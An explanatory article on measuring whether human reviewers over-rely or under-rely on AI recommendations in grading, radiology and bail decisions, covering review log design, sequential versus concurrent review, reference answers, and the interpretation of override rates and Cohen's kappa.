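# Measuring Whether Human Reviewers Rely Too Much or Too Little on AI Recommendations

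## How AI-assisted grading works and the two ways reviewers fail

In AI-assisted grading, an AI system proposes a score, verdict or label for an item, and a person accepts or changes it. "Grading" here means any case in which a person judges an item against some standard with the AI's answer in view. This includes examiners marking exams, annotators checking a model's labels on training data, evaluators checking the scores one AI model gives to another's answers, radiologists reading scans alongside detection software, and officials deciding cases with a computed risk score in the file.

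Organizations have a person review the AI's grades because the AI makes mistakes. This works only if the reviewer rejects the AI's wrong scores and keeps its right ones. But reviewers sometimes let through errors they could have caught, and sometimes throw out scores that were better than their own. Organizations can't detect either failure from the final grades alone, so they need other measurements to know how often each occurs.

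### One review from start to finish

In a chemistry exam, a marker may have to pass or fail a short written answer. The AI system processes the answer together with the marking rubric and returns a recommendation, which is the score, verdict or label it proposes for the item. It may also return a confidence figure, and it may attach a flag, a signal that the item needs a person's attention, perhaps because the handwriting is illegible. Answers that fall below a score threshold, which is a cutoff on the AI's score or confidence, go to a reviewer's queue, while recommendations above it may stand without human review. The reviewer reads the answer, sees the recommendation, and either accepts it or enters a different decision, which counts as an override.

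Texas follows roughly this plan for the written answers in its state exams (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency, an automated engine scores responses first, and at least 25 percent of them then go to human scorers, whose scores serve as a check on the engine throughout the scoring period. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from a regional education service center, says a response goes to a person if it is blank, has too few words, is mostly duplicated text, is in another language, copies heavily from the exam's reading passage, or is off topic, or if the engine's confidence is low. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that the engine performed poorly on the low-confidence responses, so the confidence threshold was picking out the answers that most needed a human scorer.

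Studies of exam grading differ on which AI grades a person should check. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, describes a system in which a person reviews every grade before it enters the official record. The AI's total scores correlated at 0.97 with the human ones but still differed by about two-thirds of a mark on average, which can decide the grade for a student on a boundary. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses statistical models of test answers to set confidence thresholds, so that people grade only where the AI's score looks unreliable. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), several language models mark the same answer, and a person steps in when they disagree. This worked for structured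 questions with a single right answer, but for work that markers judge as a whole, it was little better than sending answers to people at random.

When an item reaches a person, that person usually decides the grade. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes the standard division of labor, in which the model proposes scores and feedback and the instructor remains responsible for the final grade. This arrangement does not by itself establish whether the instructor's involvement improves the grade.

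### Accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. A reviewer over-relies if the AI passes a chemistry answer with a reversed sign in its last line and the reviewer lets the pass stand. A reviewer under-relies if the AI passes an answer that reaches the right result by an unusual route and the reviewer fails it because it does not look like the model solution. Of the 22 studies the paper reviews, 20 tested novices, so there is much less evidence on experienced professionals than the number of studies suggests.

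Both terms describe what happened to a particular recommendation. Two others describe reviewer tendencies that can produce these outcomes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead them to favor its output even when other information contradicts it. A marker shows automation bias if, after watching the AI grade eighty answers correctly, they don't finish reading the eighty-first. Automation neglect is the tendency to systematically give the AI's recommendations less weight than their accuracy warrants. A marker shows it if their own scores are less accurate than the AI's, yet they move only a token half-mark toward the AI's score whenever the two differ. Economists have measured automation neglect in radiologists.

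A reviewer who accepts a wrong AI recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, so distinguishing automation bias from ordinary error requires a comparison group without AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid participants from the recruitment website Prolific made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion chose wrongly more often than people who didn't, so the suggestions were causing errors. The Prolific participants over-relied more than the tutors on average, but the gap disappeared when the AI gave only its written reasoning. The study counted any wrong answer as over-reliance if the AI also got the question wrong. Even people without AI can therefore score above zero, so these percentages should always be compared with the comparison group's.

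### Errors of commission and omission

Over-reliance takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation, such as a pass for an answer that should fail. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem that the AI did not flag, such as a paragraph copied from a classmate. The distinction comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. The psychologist Linda Skitka describes one of the clearest demonstrations, a flight simulation, in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

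Eighty undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended an action. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong recommendation on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate, so a student who checked the gauges could have caught all 12 failures.

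Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because they caught many more of the events for which the aid gave a correct prompt. An assistant can raise total accuracy while causing new errors, so a rise in accuracy after an AI system is introduced is weak evidence of how carefully people are checking it.

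The participants were students doing several tasks at once in a laboratory, and a marker with a stack of scripts works under a different kind of pressure. But expertise does not seem to prevent complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found it among experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

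In grading, omissions are harder to count because some answers never reach a reviewer. If the threshold lets an answer through without human review, a problem missed in it is a fault in the threshold and shouldn't be counted against a reviewer. Reviewers should be assessed only on the answers they saw.

### Trust and reliance

Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI is not enough to measure how much they rely on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes the two. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, what the person does with the recommendation. Trust makes people more likely to rely on the AI, but workload, time pressure and confidence in their own ability also affect whether they do. A marker with 300 scripts due by Friday may accept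 recommendations that she does not much believe in.

Reviewers' stated trust in an aid can differ widely from how much they rely on it. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid was right about 81 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Their answers on a questionnaire would have looked skeptical, yet they followed most of the aid's wrong directives. A trust survey can help explain why reviewers behave as they do, but a finding of over-reliance or under-reliance has to rest on their decisions, scored against answers known to be right.

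### Where the concepts come from

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field its two basic terms, "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley said that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

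Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, later studied why people reject a system that outperforms them. In most of the five studies, participants predicted how well business students had done from their application files. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model's results, and therefore its mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not, even though 83 percent of those who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing a human's errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the human. Among participants who had seen the model outperform the human, the drop in choosing the model remained statistically significant in three of the four studies that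 allowed the comparison.

Algorithm aversion is a plausible cause of neglect in grading, since reviewers see the AI's mistakes every day. The experiments do not show how large the effect would be in grading, because participants chose once, in advance, between the model and a human, while a reviewer decides separately for each answer whether to take the AI's advice.

European law also addresses over-reliance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers to override the output and to stay aware that they may follow it automatically or too readily. Under a 2026 amendment (on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), this duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including exam scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated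 products.

### Why one workforce can show both failures

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* that research had found human operators often both under-used automated aids and relied on them too much. A single scale from gullible to stubborn therefore does not fit the evidence well.

If an AI grades 1,000 pass/fail answers and is right on 900, over-reliance can occur only on the 100 wrong recommendations and under-reliance only on the 900 right ones. The same reviewer can therefore make both kinds of error, and neither cancels the other. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation gets 900 final decisions right. A reviewer who ignores the AI, and whose own initial judgment is right on 850 answers, gets 850 right. Compared with accepting everything, each override of a wrong recommendation adds one right decision and each override of a right recommendation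 removes one, so a reviewer can exceed 900 only by overriding more wrong recommendations than right ones. This requires discrimination, the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, which is different from a general willingness or unwillingness to follow the AI.

Lee and See similarly distinguish calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do, from resolution, which is how finely that trust varies with differences in the automation's capability. A reviewer may correctly believe that the AI is right nine times in ten but trust every score equally. If the AI is excellent on algebra and poor on hand-drawn diagrams, this reviewer will question too many algebra scores and accept too many diagram scores, even though their average level of trust is appropriate.

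The same reviewer can also rely on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Romeo and Conti (2025) point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, in their review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. People who are confident in their own judgment and know little about how the AI works may over-rely on a model that agrees with them and under-rely on one that might correct them. A severe marker would then accept the AI's incorrect fails and override its correct passes. Both errors lower students' marks. Telling this marker to trust the AI more would reduce the mistaken overrides, but the marker would also accept more of the incorrect fails.

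## What to record during review

Studitory, an online study platform, started using an AI marking system in early 2026. By 7 March, the system had processed 3,166 answers, and people had overridden 92 of its marks (2.91 percent). The low rate could mean that the marks were good or that hardly anyone looked at them. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) acknowledges that it is impossible to tell which from the logs. The platform had fields for ratings and comments, but nobody had filled them in, and no reasons were recorded for the 92 overrides.

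A usable log must include the final grade, the reviewer's own view of the answer, what the reviewer saw and when, and which decision was right.

### The fields of a usable log

The 1,000-answer example shows what each field adds. It builds on the invented case in the previous section, where the AI was right on 900 pass/fail answers and the reviewer's initial judgment on 850. The reviewer now enters that judgment before the AI's recommendation appears. Both are right on 780 answers, only the AI on 120, only the reviewer on 70, and neither on 30. They therefore disagree at first on 190 answers, three of which might look like this in the log:

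| Field | What it makes measurable | Answer 412 | Answer 413 | Answer 414 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Agreement and overrides | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AI confidence | Whether reviewers look harder at doubtful recommendations | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Model version | Changes in the AI, as opposed to changes in reviewers | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| AI output seen | The recommendation's influence | After 40 s | After 65 s | After 52 s |
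| Initial judgment | Changes of mind | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Final decision | The result of the review | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Total time | Possible signs of skimming | 44 s | 95 s | 55 s |
| Reason for override | Causes of disagreement | – | Valid method missing from rubric | None given |
| Reviewer | Differences between people | R07 | R07 | R07 |
| Reference answer | Who was right | Fail | Pass | Pass |

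The reviewer first judged answer 412 correctly, then saw the AI's mistaken pass and switched to it within four seconds. Without a record of the initial judgment, this row would look the same as one where the reviewer and the AI had independently made the same mistake. The reviewer overrode the AI on both answers 413 and 414, and the reference answer is needed to tell which override was correct.

The log should record whether the AI's output appeared and when, because the order can change its influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary and a set of user reviews, and rated their attitude and intention to buy. The summary influenced ratings more when it came first, while the user reviews had the same influence in either position.

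An unrecorded model update can look like a change in the reviewers. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* guarded against this by fixing the model version, turning off automatic updates and saving the settings at the start of the session. Review times also need some cleaning because people take breaks. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a study of veterinary radiologists, excluded from its timing analysis any image that took longer than 15 minutes, about 3 percent of cases.

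Bulk acceptance needs its own mark in the log. The grading platform in *OASIS* (2026) follows good practice by keeping both the AI's score and the history of human decisions. But it also lets reviewers accept many high-confidence scores at once, and its three statuses are "pending," "accepted" and "reviewed" (a person overrode the score). Those statuses alone do not distinguish an answer that someone read closely before accepting from one accepted in a batch.

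Recording reviewer and item identifiers lets an analyst distinguish a strict reviewer from a hard set of answers. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) does this with a regression model that estimates an effect for each grader, each item, and each pairing of grader and item. The pairing effects help show whether graders disagree at random or in a consistent pattern, which an ordinary agreement statistic cannot do. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated scores from human and AI graders.

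### When the reviewer sees the AI's output

In concurrent review, reviewers see the recommendation together with the answer. This adds no work, and if reference answers are available, it makes it possible to count how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. But the log does not record what the reviewer would have decided without the recommendation, so nobody can tell whether an accepted recommendation changed the decision or merely matched it.

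In sequential review, reviewers make an initial judgment, then see the AI's output and can revise their answer. Radiologists call this the "second-reader" approach, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure and four used a concurrent one (some used both). Researchers favor the sequential procedure because they need the initial judgment to measure whether reviewers switch to the AI's answer.

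However, asking reviewers for an initial judgment may change how they treat the recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (the concurrent group), and eight saw it only after entering provisional diagnoses (the sequential group). Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91 percent of findings in the concurrent group and 89 percent in the sequential group. When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists agreed 71 percent of the time in the concurrent group and 65 percent in the sequential group.

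The sequential group agreed with the AI less often, but its accuracy was not consistently better. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, the group was more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent against 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 percent against 96). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance. More notably, the sequential group rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing the AI's output. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, a number equal to 5 percent of their initial disagreements with the AI.

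Sequential review did not take longer in this study, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Fogliato and colleagues also summarize earlier experiments with laypeople. In one, sequential review reduced reliance on wrong advice, in another it slightly improved predictions, and in a third it made no difference. Still, a team that tests its reviewers sequentially but runs its live queue concurrently may well underestimate how much those reviewers follow the AI in daily work.

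A third arrangement hides the recommendation on a random share of items. The system still computes and stores it, which Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people had to post cash bail. The judge's decision matched the recommendation of a risk assessment tool in 75.5 percent of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9 percent when the judge could not. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which indicates much less reliance than the 75.5 percent figure alone would suggest.

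Blind items, which reviewers judge without seeing the AI's recommendation, show the AI's average effect but not its effect on any one item, because nobody observes what the same reviewer would have decided in the other condition. Reviewers also lose whatever help the AI would have given on those items.

Mixing blind and assisted items in one reviewer's queue can also change how the reviewer handles both. In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the recommendation only on even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge in this position may ignore the scores to stay consistent, or may infer a pattern from them and apply it to the cases without scores. Either way, the trial would not accurately show what happens when the scores appear on every case. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomized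 trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how people's behavior changes with repeated exposure.

Their solution is to randomize people instead of items. Some reviewers always see the AI's output, some never do, and others start or stop seeing it at staggered times. Comparing the groups at a given time *t* splits the total effect of assistance, τ, into two parts:

τ*ₜ* = δ*ₜ* + Δ*ₜ*

Here δ is the immediate effect on a reviewer who gets the AI's help for the first time at *t*, and Δ is the additional effect of having had it all along. A positive δ with a negative Δ means the AI helps at first but the benefit fades with use. Comparing reviewers who lose access with people who never had the AI shows whether the first group's unaided judgment has deteriorated.

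This design needs many reviewers. Assigning each reviewer to always or never see recommendations is more efficient, but measures only the total effect. A department with four markers is too small to do much of either. It can still hide a random share of recommendations, but the result will describe markers who are used to having some hidden.

### How to get reference answers

None of these arrangements shows whether the reviewer or the AI was right. Someone has to produce a reference answer without seeing the AI's output, unless the organizer already knows the right answer, as with seeded errors (wrong recommendations deliberately placed in the queue).

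One method is blind double grading, in which at least two people grade the same item independently. Fogliato and colleagues had labels from 10 to 13 radiologists for each X-ray in their study and counted a finding as present if at least half had reported it. The radiologists agreed only weakly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports that calculus graders also disagree, especially on borderline or unconventional answers. Every individual grade is therefore worth keeping along with the majority verdict, so that an analyst can check whether a result holds on the answers where graders agreed.

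Expert adjudication takes less work, because a senior grader looks only at the items on which others differ. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) suggests a version for national exams in which a human and a machine each rate the essays and a human moderator handles large discrepancies. That may be sensible for grading, but it is a poor way to produce reference answers, because the AI's output affects which items are checked again. In the 1,000-answer example, an adjudicator who settled all 190 disagreements correctly would never see the 30 answers on which the AI and the reviewer were both wrong. The AI would appear to be right on 930 answers instead of 900, and the reviewer on 880 instead of 850.

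*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, makes the same point that arbitration can correct the AI's errors only when the human readers do not share them. The study's reference standard included the participating readers' own initial labels, which may have made those readers look more accurate than they were.

Outcomes such as a biopsy result or a missed court date do not depend on any grader's opinion, but they arrive late and often exist for only some cases. Most exam answers have no such outcome.

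Grades that a reviewer assigns before seeing the AI's output can lose their independence if the reviewer revises them afterwards, so corrections belong in a new column of the log, next to the original grades. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the instructor graded the papers before looking at any AI output and kept the two sets of scores in separate files. He then compared them and re-examined the larger disagreements. He raised eight of his own grades to match the AI's and overrode seven of the AI's, among other changes, and computed all the published statistics on the reconciled grades. The changes affected only 19 of 440 scores and may all have been justified, but most of them brought the two sets of scores closer together. The 0.97 correlation between human and AI totals therefore doesn't come from a purely blind comparison.

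### How AI suggestions contaminate reference answers

Reference answers are distorted much more when the people making them see the AI's suggestions as they work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The annotators, hired online, labeled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme. A control group worked unaided, while other groups saw labels suggested by a language model, either in a plain list, in a list identified as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

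In the main New York experiment, annotators' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 percent when they worked unaided and by 81 to 87 percent when they saw its suggestions. This changed the findings. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while those who saw suggestions found it in 19.

The researchers then scored the models against both sets of labels using F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are also in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's labels that the model also applied. F1 is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of labels in the two sets. If a model applies a label to 10 excerpts and the reference applies it to 8, with 6 in common, F1 is 12/18, or 0.67. If the people making the reference see the model's output and adopt three of its four extra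 labels, the reference grows to 11 and the overlap to 9. F1 then rises to 18/21, or 0.86, with no change in the model.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its suggestions in view. For Llama 3.1, tested in the same way, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest increase on a single label was from 0.20 to 0.76, for remarks about health education and support from community organizations.

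Ordinary quality checks would not have caught this. The annotators failed about as many comprehension checks with suggestions as without, and they felt more confident with them. People who see the same suggestions also agree with one another more, which is usually taken as a sign of reliable labels. Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds unaided, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

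The tasks were subjective and the annotators were not experts, so the effect may be smaller for experienced markers grading questions with one right answer. The experiment also doesn't show that the unaided labels were better. But labels that people made while seeing a model's suggestions are not an independent test of that model.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo tried to limit a model's influence on annotators when relabeling sentences by what they imply about the speaker, such as age or diet. Annotators made their own judgments before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then audited a random selection and reviewed some of the cases where the model and the annotator disagreed, keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The random audits can catch errors that the annotator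 and the model share. Some of the model's influence probably remained, since the experts had used a language model to help write the labeling guidelines.

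## Reading override rates and agreement patterns

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers change, and the agreement rate is the remainder. An organization can compute the override rate from just the recommendations and the final decisions, so it is often the only figure available, as it was at Studitory. Careful and careless reviewers can have the same override rate, so it is a poor measure of how well people review.

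### Why no override rate is right in itself

Let *p* be the probability that a recommendation is right, *u* the rate at which reviewers reject right recommendations, and *v* the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Then:

override rate = *p*·*u* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)

Even when *p* is known, this is one equation with two unknowns. Suppose three reviewers each override 100 recommendations in the 1,000-answer example, where the AI is right on 900 answers. Reviewer A overrides exactly the 100 wrong ones. Reviewer B overrides at random, so on average 10 of the overridden recommendations are wrong and 90 are right. Reviewer C overrides 60 wrong ones and 40 right ones.

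| Reviewer | Right recommendations rejected (*u*) | Wrong recommendations accepted (*v*) | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 900 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 10% | 100% |
| B | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10% | 82% |
| C | 40 of 900 (4.4%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 10% | 92% |

The AI alone scores 90 percent, so B's review makes the grades worse than no review would. All three override rates equal the AI's error rate, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that the reviewers are catching the errors.

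The three differ in the share of their overrides that are correct. If *r* is the override rate and *c* is that share, then for pass/fail decisions:

final accuracy = *p* + *r*(2*c* − 1)

For C, this gives 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.92. Review therefore improves on the AI's accuracy only when *c* is above one half. Checking a random sample of overridden answers against reference answers is enough to estimate *c*. On a scale with more than two scores, the formula overestimates accuracy after review, because a reviewer may replace one wrong score with another.

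The override rate limits how many AI errors reviewers could have corrected. If the AI is wrong more often than reviewers override it, they must have accepted some wrong recommendations. People at Studitory overrode 2.91 percent of the marks, so if the AI had been wrong on 10 percent, at least 7 percent of the final marks would have been wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. That conclusion is sound only if the operator has reviewed enough items. If an AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, a reviewer who checks 20 items has a 67 percent chance of seeing no errors.

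Bail judges are real counterparts to A, B and C. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. Each judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation. The outcome was misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again.

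A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky or because she prefers to release fewer people. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared the rate of defendant misconduct under each judge with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so the researchers estimated it from the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Without that estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, with the extremes set by assuming that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have offended.

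With it, they found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. Yet the stronger and weaker judges overrode it at similar rates, for defendants with similar risk levels and recorded characteristics, so counting overrides would not have distinguished the two groups.

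### Breaking the rate down by direction and confidence

Calculating the override rate separately for each type of recommendation can reveal a reviewer who overrides mostly in one direction. Suppose the AI recommends a pass on 700 of the 1,000 answers and a fail on 300. One marker overrides 70 passes and 30 fails, which is 10 percent of each. Another overrides 98 passes and 2 fails, which is the same overall rate but 14 percent of the passes and less than 1 percent of the fails. The second marker may be too severe, or the AI may be too lenient. Reference answers for a few dozen of the overridden passes would help determine which.

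Splitting the override rate by AI confidence can reveal more about a reviewer's accuracy if the confidence figures are calibrated, meaning that recommendations made with 95 percent confidence are right 95 percent of the time. Suppose 800 of the recommendations have 95 percent confidence and 200 have 70 percent. The AI is then wrong on about 40 of the 800 and 60 of the 200. Reviewer B, who overrides at random, changes about 80 in the high-confidence group and 20 in the low-confidence group. At least 40 of the 80 high-confidence overrides were mistakes, because only 40 of those recommendations were wrong. In the low-confidence group, B left at least 40 wrong recommendations unchanged. B's accuracy therefore cannot be above 92 percent, although the overall override rate alone was compatible with 100 percent. Checking the calibration requires reference answers, but not for the items B reviewed.

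Splits by reviewer and by time are harder to interpret, as a large study of hospital radiologists demonstrates.

### Agreement in the pulmonary embolism study

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows a hospital system that introduced AI software at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The software detects pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots that block arteries in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024. Almost half of the scans predate the software, and the comparisons between radiologists and the AI use 53,880 scans read by 169 radiologists.

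When the AI detected a clot, the software moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious region. Otherwise, the scan kept its place and had a grey marker. Radiologists had almost always opened the scan before the alert arrived, but the data include only the diagnosis in the signed report, not their initial judgment.

| | Radiologist: clot | Radiologist: no clot |
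|---|---|---|
| **AI: clot** | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| **AI: no clot** | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists overrode the AI on 3.3 percent of scans, with nearly equal numbers of positive and negative findings overridden. Because the AI found no clot in most scans, they overrode a much larger share of its positive findings. On average, radiologists agreed with 84 percent of its positive findings and 97 percent of its negative ones. Weighting every scan equally, instead of every radiologist, gives 83.7 and 98.2 percent.

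The rarity of clots would produce this gap even if radiologists treated positive and negative findings alike, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take it to mean that radiologists accept negative findings more readily. They cite a meta-analysis in which AI tools detected 88 percent of clots and correctly cleared 86 percent of scans without one. If 10 percent of patients have a clot, such a tool is wrong on 59 percent of its positive findings and only 1.5 percent of its negative ones, so a perfect radiologist would reject a much larger share of the positives. The hospital's software must have been more precise, since it flagged only about 11 percent of scans, so its error rates would differ less, but in the same direction. A fair test of whether radiologists resist positive findings would compare the rejection rate with the AI's error rate for each kind of finding, and the study doesn't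 have those error rates.

### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Rarity also inflates overall agreement. A radiologist who reported "no clot" on every scan would have agreed with this AI 89 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for such agreement by comparing the observed rate, *p*ₒ, with the rate expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In the table above, observed agreement is 8.9 + 87.8 = 96.7 percent. The AI found a clot in 10.6 percent of scans and the radiologists in 10.5 percent. If each had picked scans at random at those rates, both would have said "clot" on 0.106 × 0.105 = 1.1 percent of scans and "no clot" on 0.894 × 0.895 = 80.0 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 81.1 percent, and

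κ = (0.967 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811) ≈ 0.83

Agreement was therefore much higher than the rarity of clots alone would explain. But kappa is hard to compare between settings because it depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose an AI passes 700 of 1,000 exam answers, and a marker overrides 10 percent of its passes and 10 percent of its fails. Agreement is 90 percent and kappa is 0.77. If the AI passes 950 and the marker overrides at the same rates, agreement is still 90 percent, but kappa drops to 0.43. A team whose kappa falls after an easy exam should check the pass rate before blaming the markers.

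Kappa also doesn't remove the AI's influence. It corrects only for the agreement expected if the two sets of decisions were unrelated, and the radiologists made theirs with the AI's finding on the screen. Measuring that influence requires comparing cases decided with and without the recommendation, as in the Dane County bail trial. The pulmonary embolism study has no such comparison, because the AI's findings exist only for scans made after the software was introduced. Running the software on the 54,150 earlier scans would give a kappa for radiologists who had never seen its output, and the difference between that figure and 0.83 would roughly indicate the AI's influence.

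Kappa also doesn't separate good reviewers from bad ones. If reviewers A, B and C override the same number of passes and the same number of fails, all three have the same kappa with the AI, even if some of them make more correct overrides than others.

### Why falling disagreement has two explanations

In the first year of the software's use, radiologists rejected about 30 percent of its positive findings. By the second year they rejected about 12 percent, and the rate then leveled off. They disagreed with 2 to 3 percent of its negative findings throughout.

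The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that they cannot tell which, and the override formula explains why. Take 100 scans on which the AI reports a clot:

- **Learning:** The AI is right on 88. At first, radiologists reject the 12 false alarms and also 18 real clots. Later they reject only the false alarms, and their accuracy on these scans rises from 82 to 100 percent.
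- **Deference:** The AI is right on 70. At first, radiologists reject all 30 false alarms. Later they reject only 12 and let 18 through, and their accuracy falls from 100 to 82 percent.

Either explanation would produce the fall from 30 rejections to 12. To distinguish between them, we would need reference answers for a sample of flagged scans from each year. Both could also be partly true. Over the same period, the software's interface improved and new sites joined. Hospitals also have reason to encourage agreement with positive findings, since a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit.

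Patient outcomes do not show whether reviewers relied on the AI appropriately either. The study describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 percent after the rollout. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56 to 75 percent, so the patients may have been sicker.

A smaller British study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), removed some of these complications. Four readers at each of two National Health Service trusts accepted or rejected an AI's findings on 180 chest X-rays, over ten sessions in three months. The software did not change during the study, and all the readers at a site worked through the same X-rays. Agreement was stable at one site and rose at the other, which the researchers interpret as a sign of developing automation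 bias. That is possible, but they did not score the readers or the AI against reference answers, so the readers at the second site may instead have correctly learned that the AI was more reliable than they first thought.

### Differences between radiologists

The average rejection rate was stable after year two, but rates varied widely among radiologists. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20 percent to zero over five years. At the 95th percentile, the rate dropped from about 65 percent to 30 by year two and then rose again to about 50. A hospital that tracked only the average would have wrongly concluded that behavior had stabilized.

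Some of this spread is noise. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read 300 between them, or about seven each, and the AI flagged roughly one scan in nine. Many of them would have seen one flagged scan or none, and a radiologist who saw only one and rejected it has a rejection rate of 100 percent.

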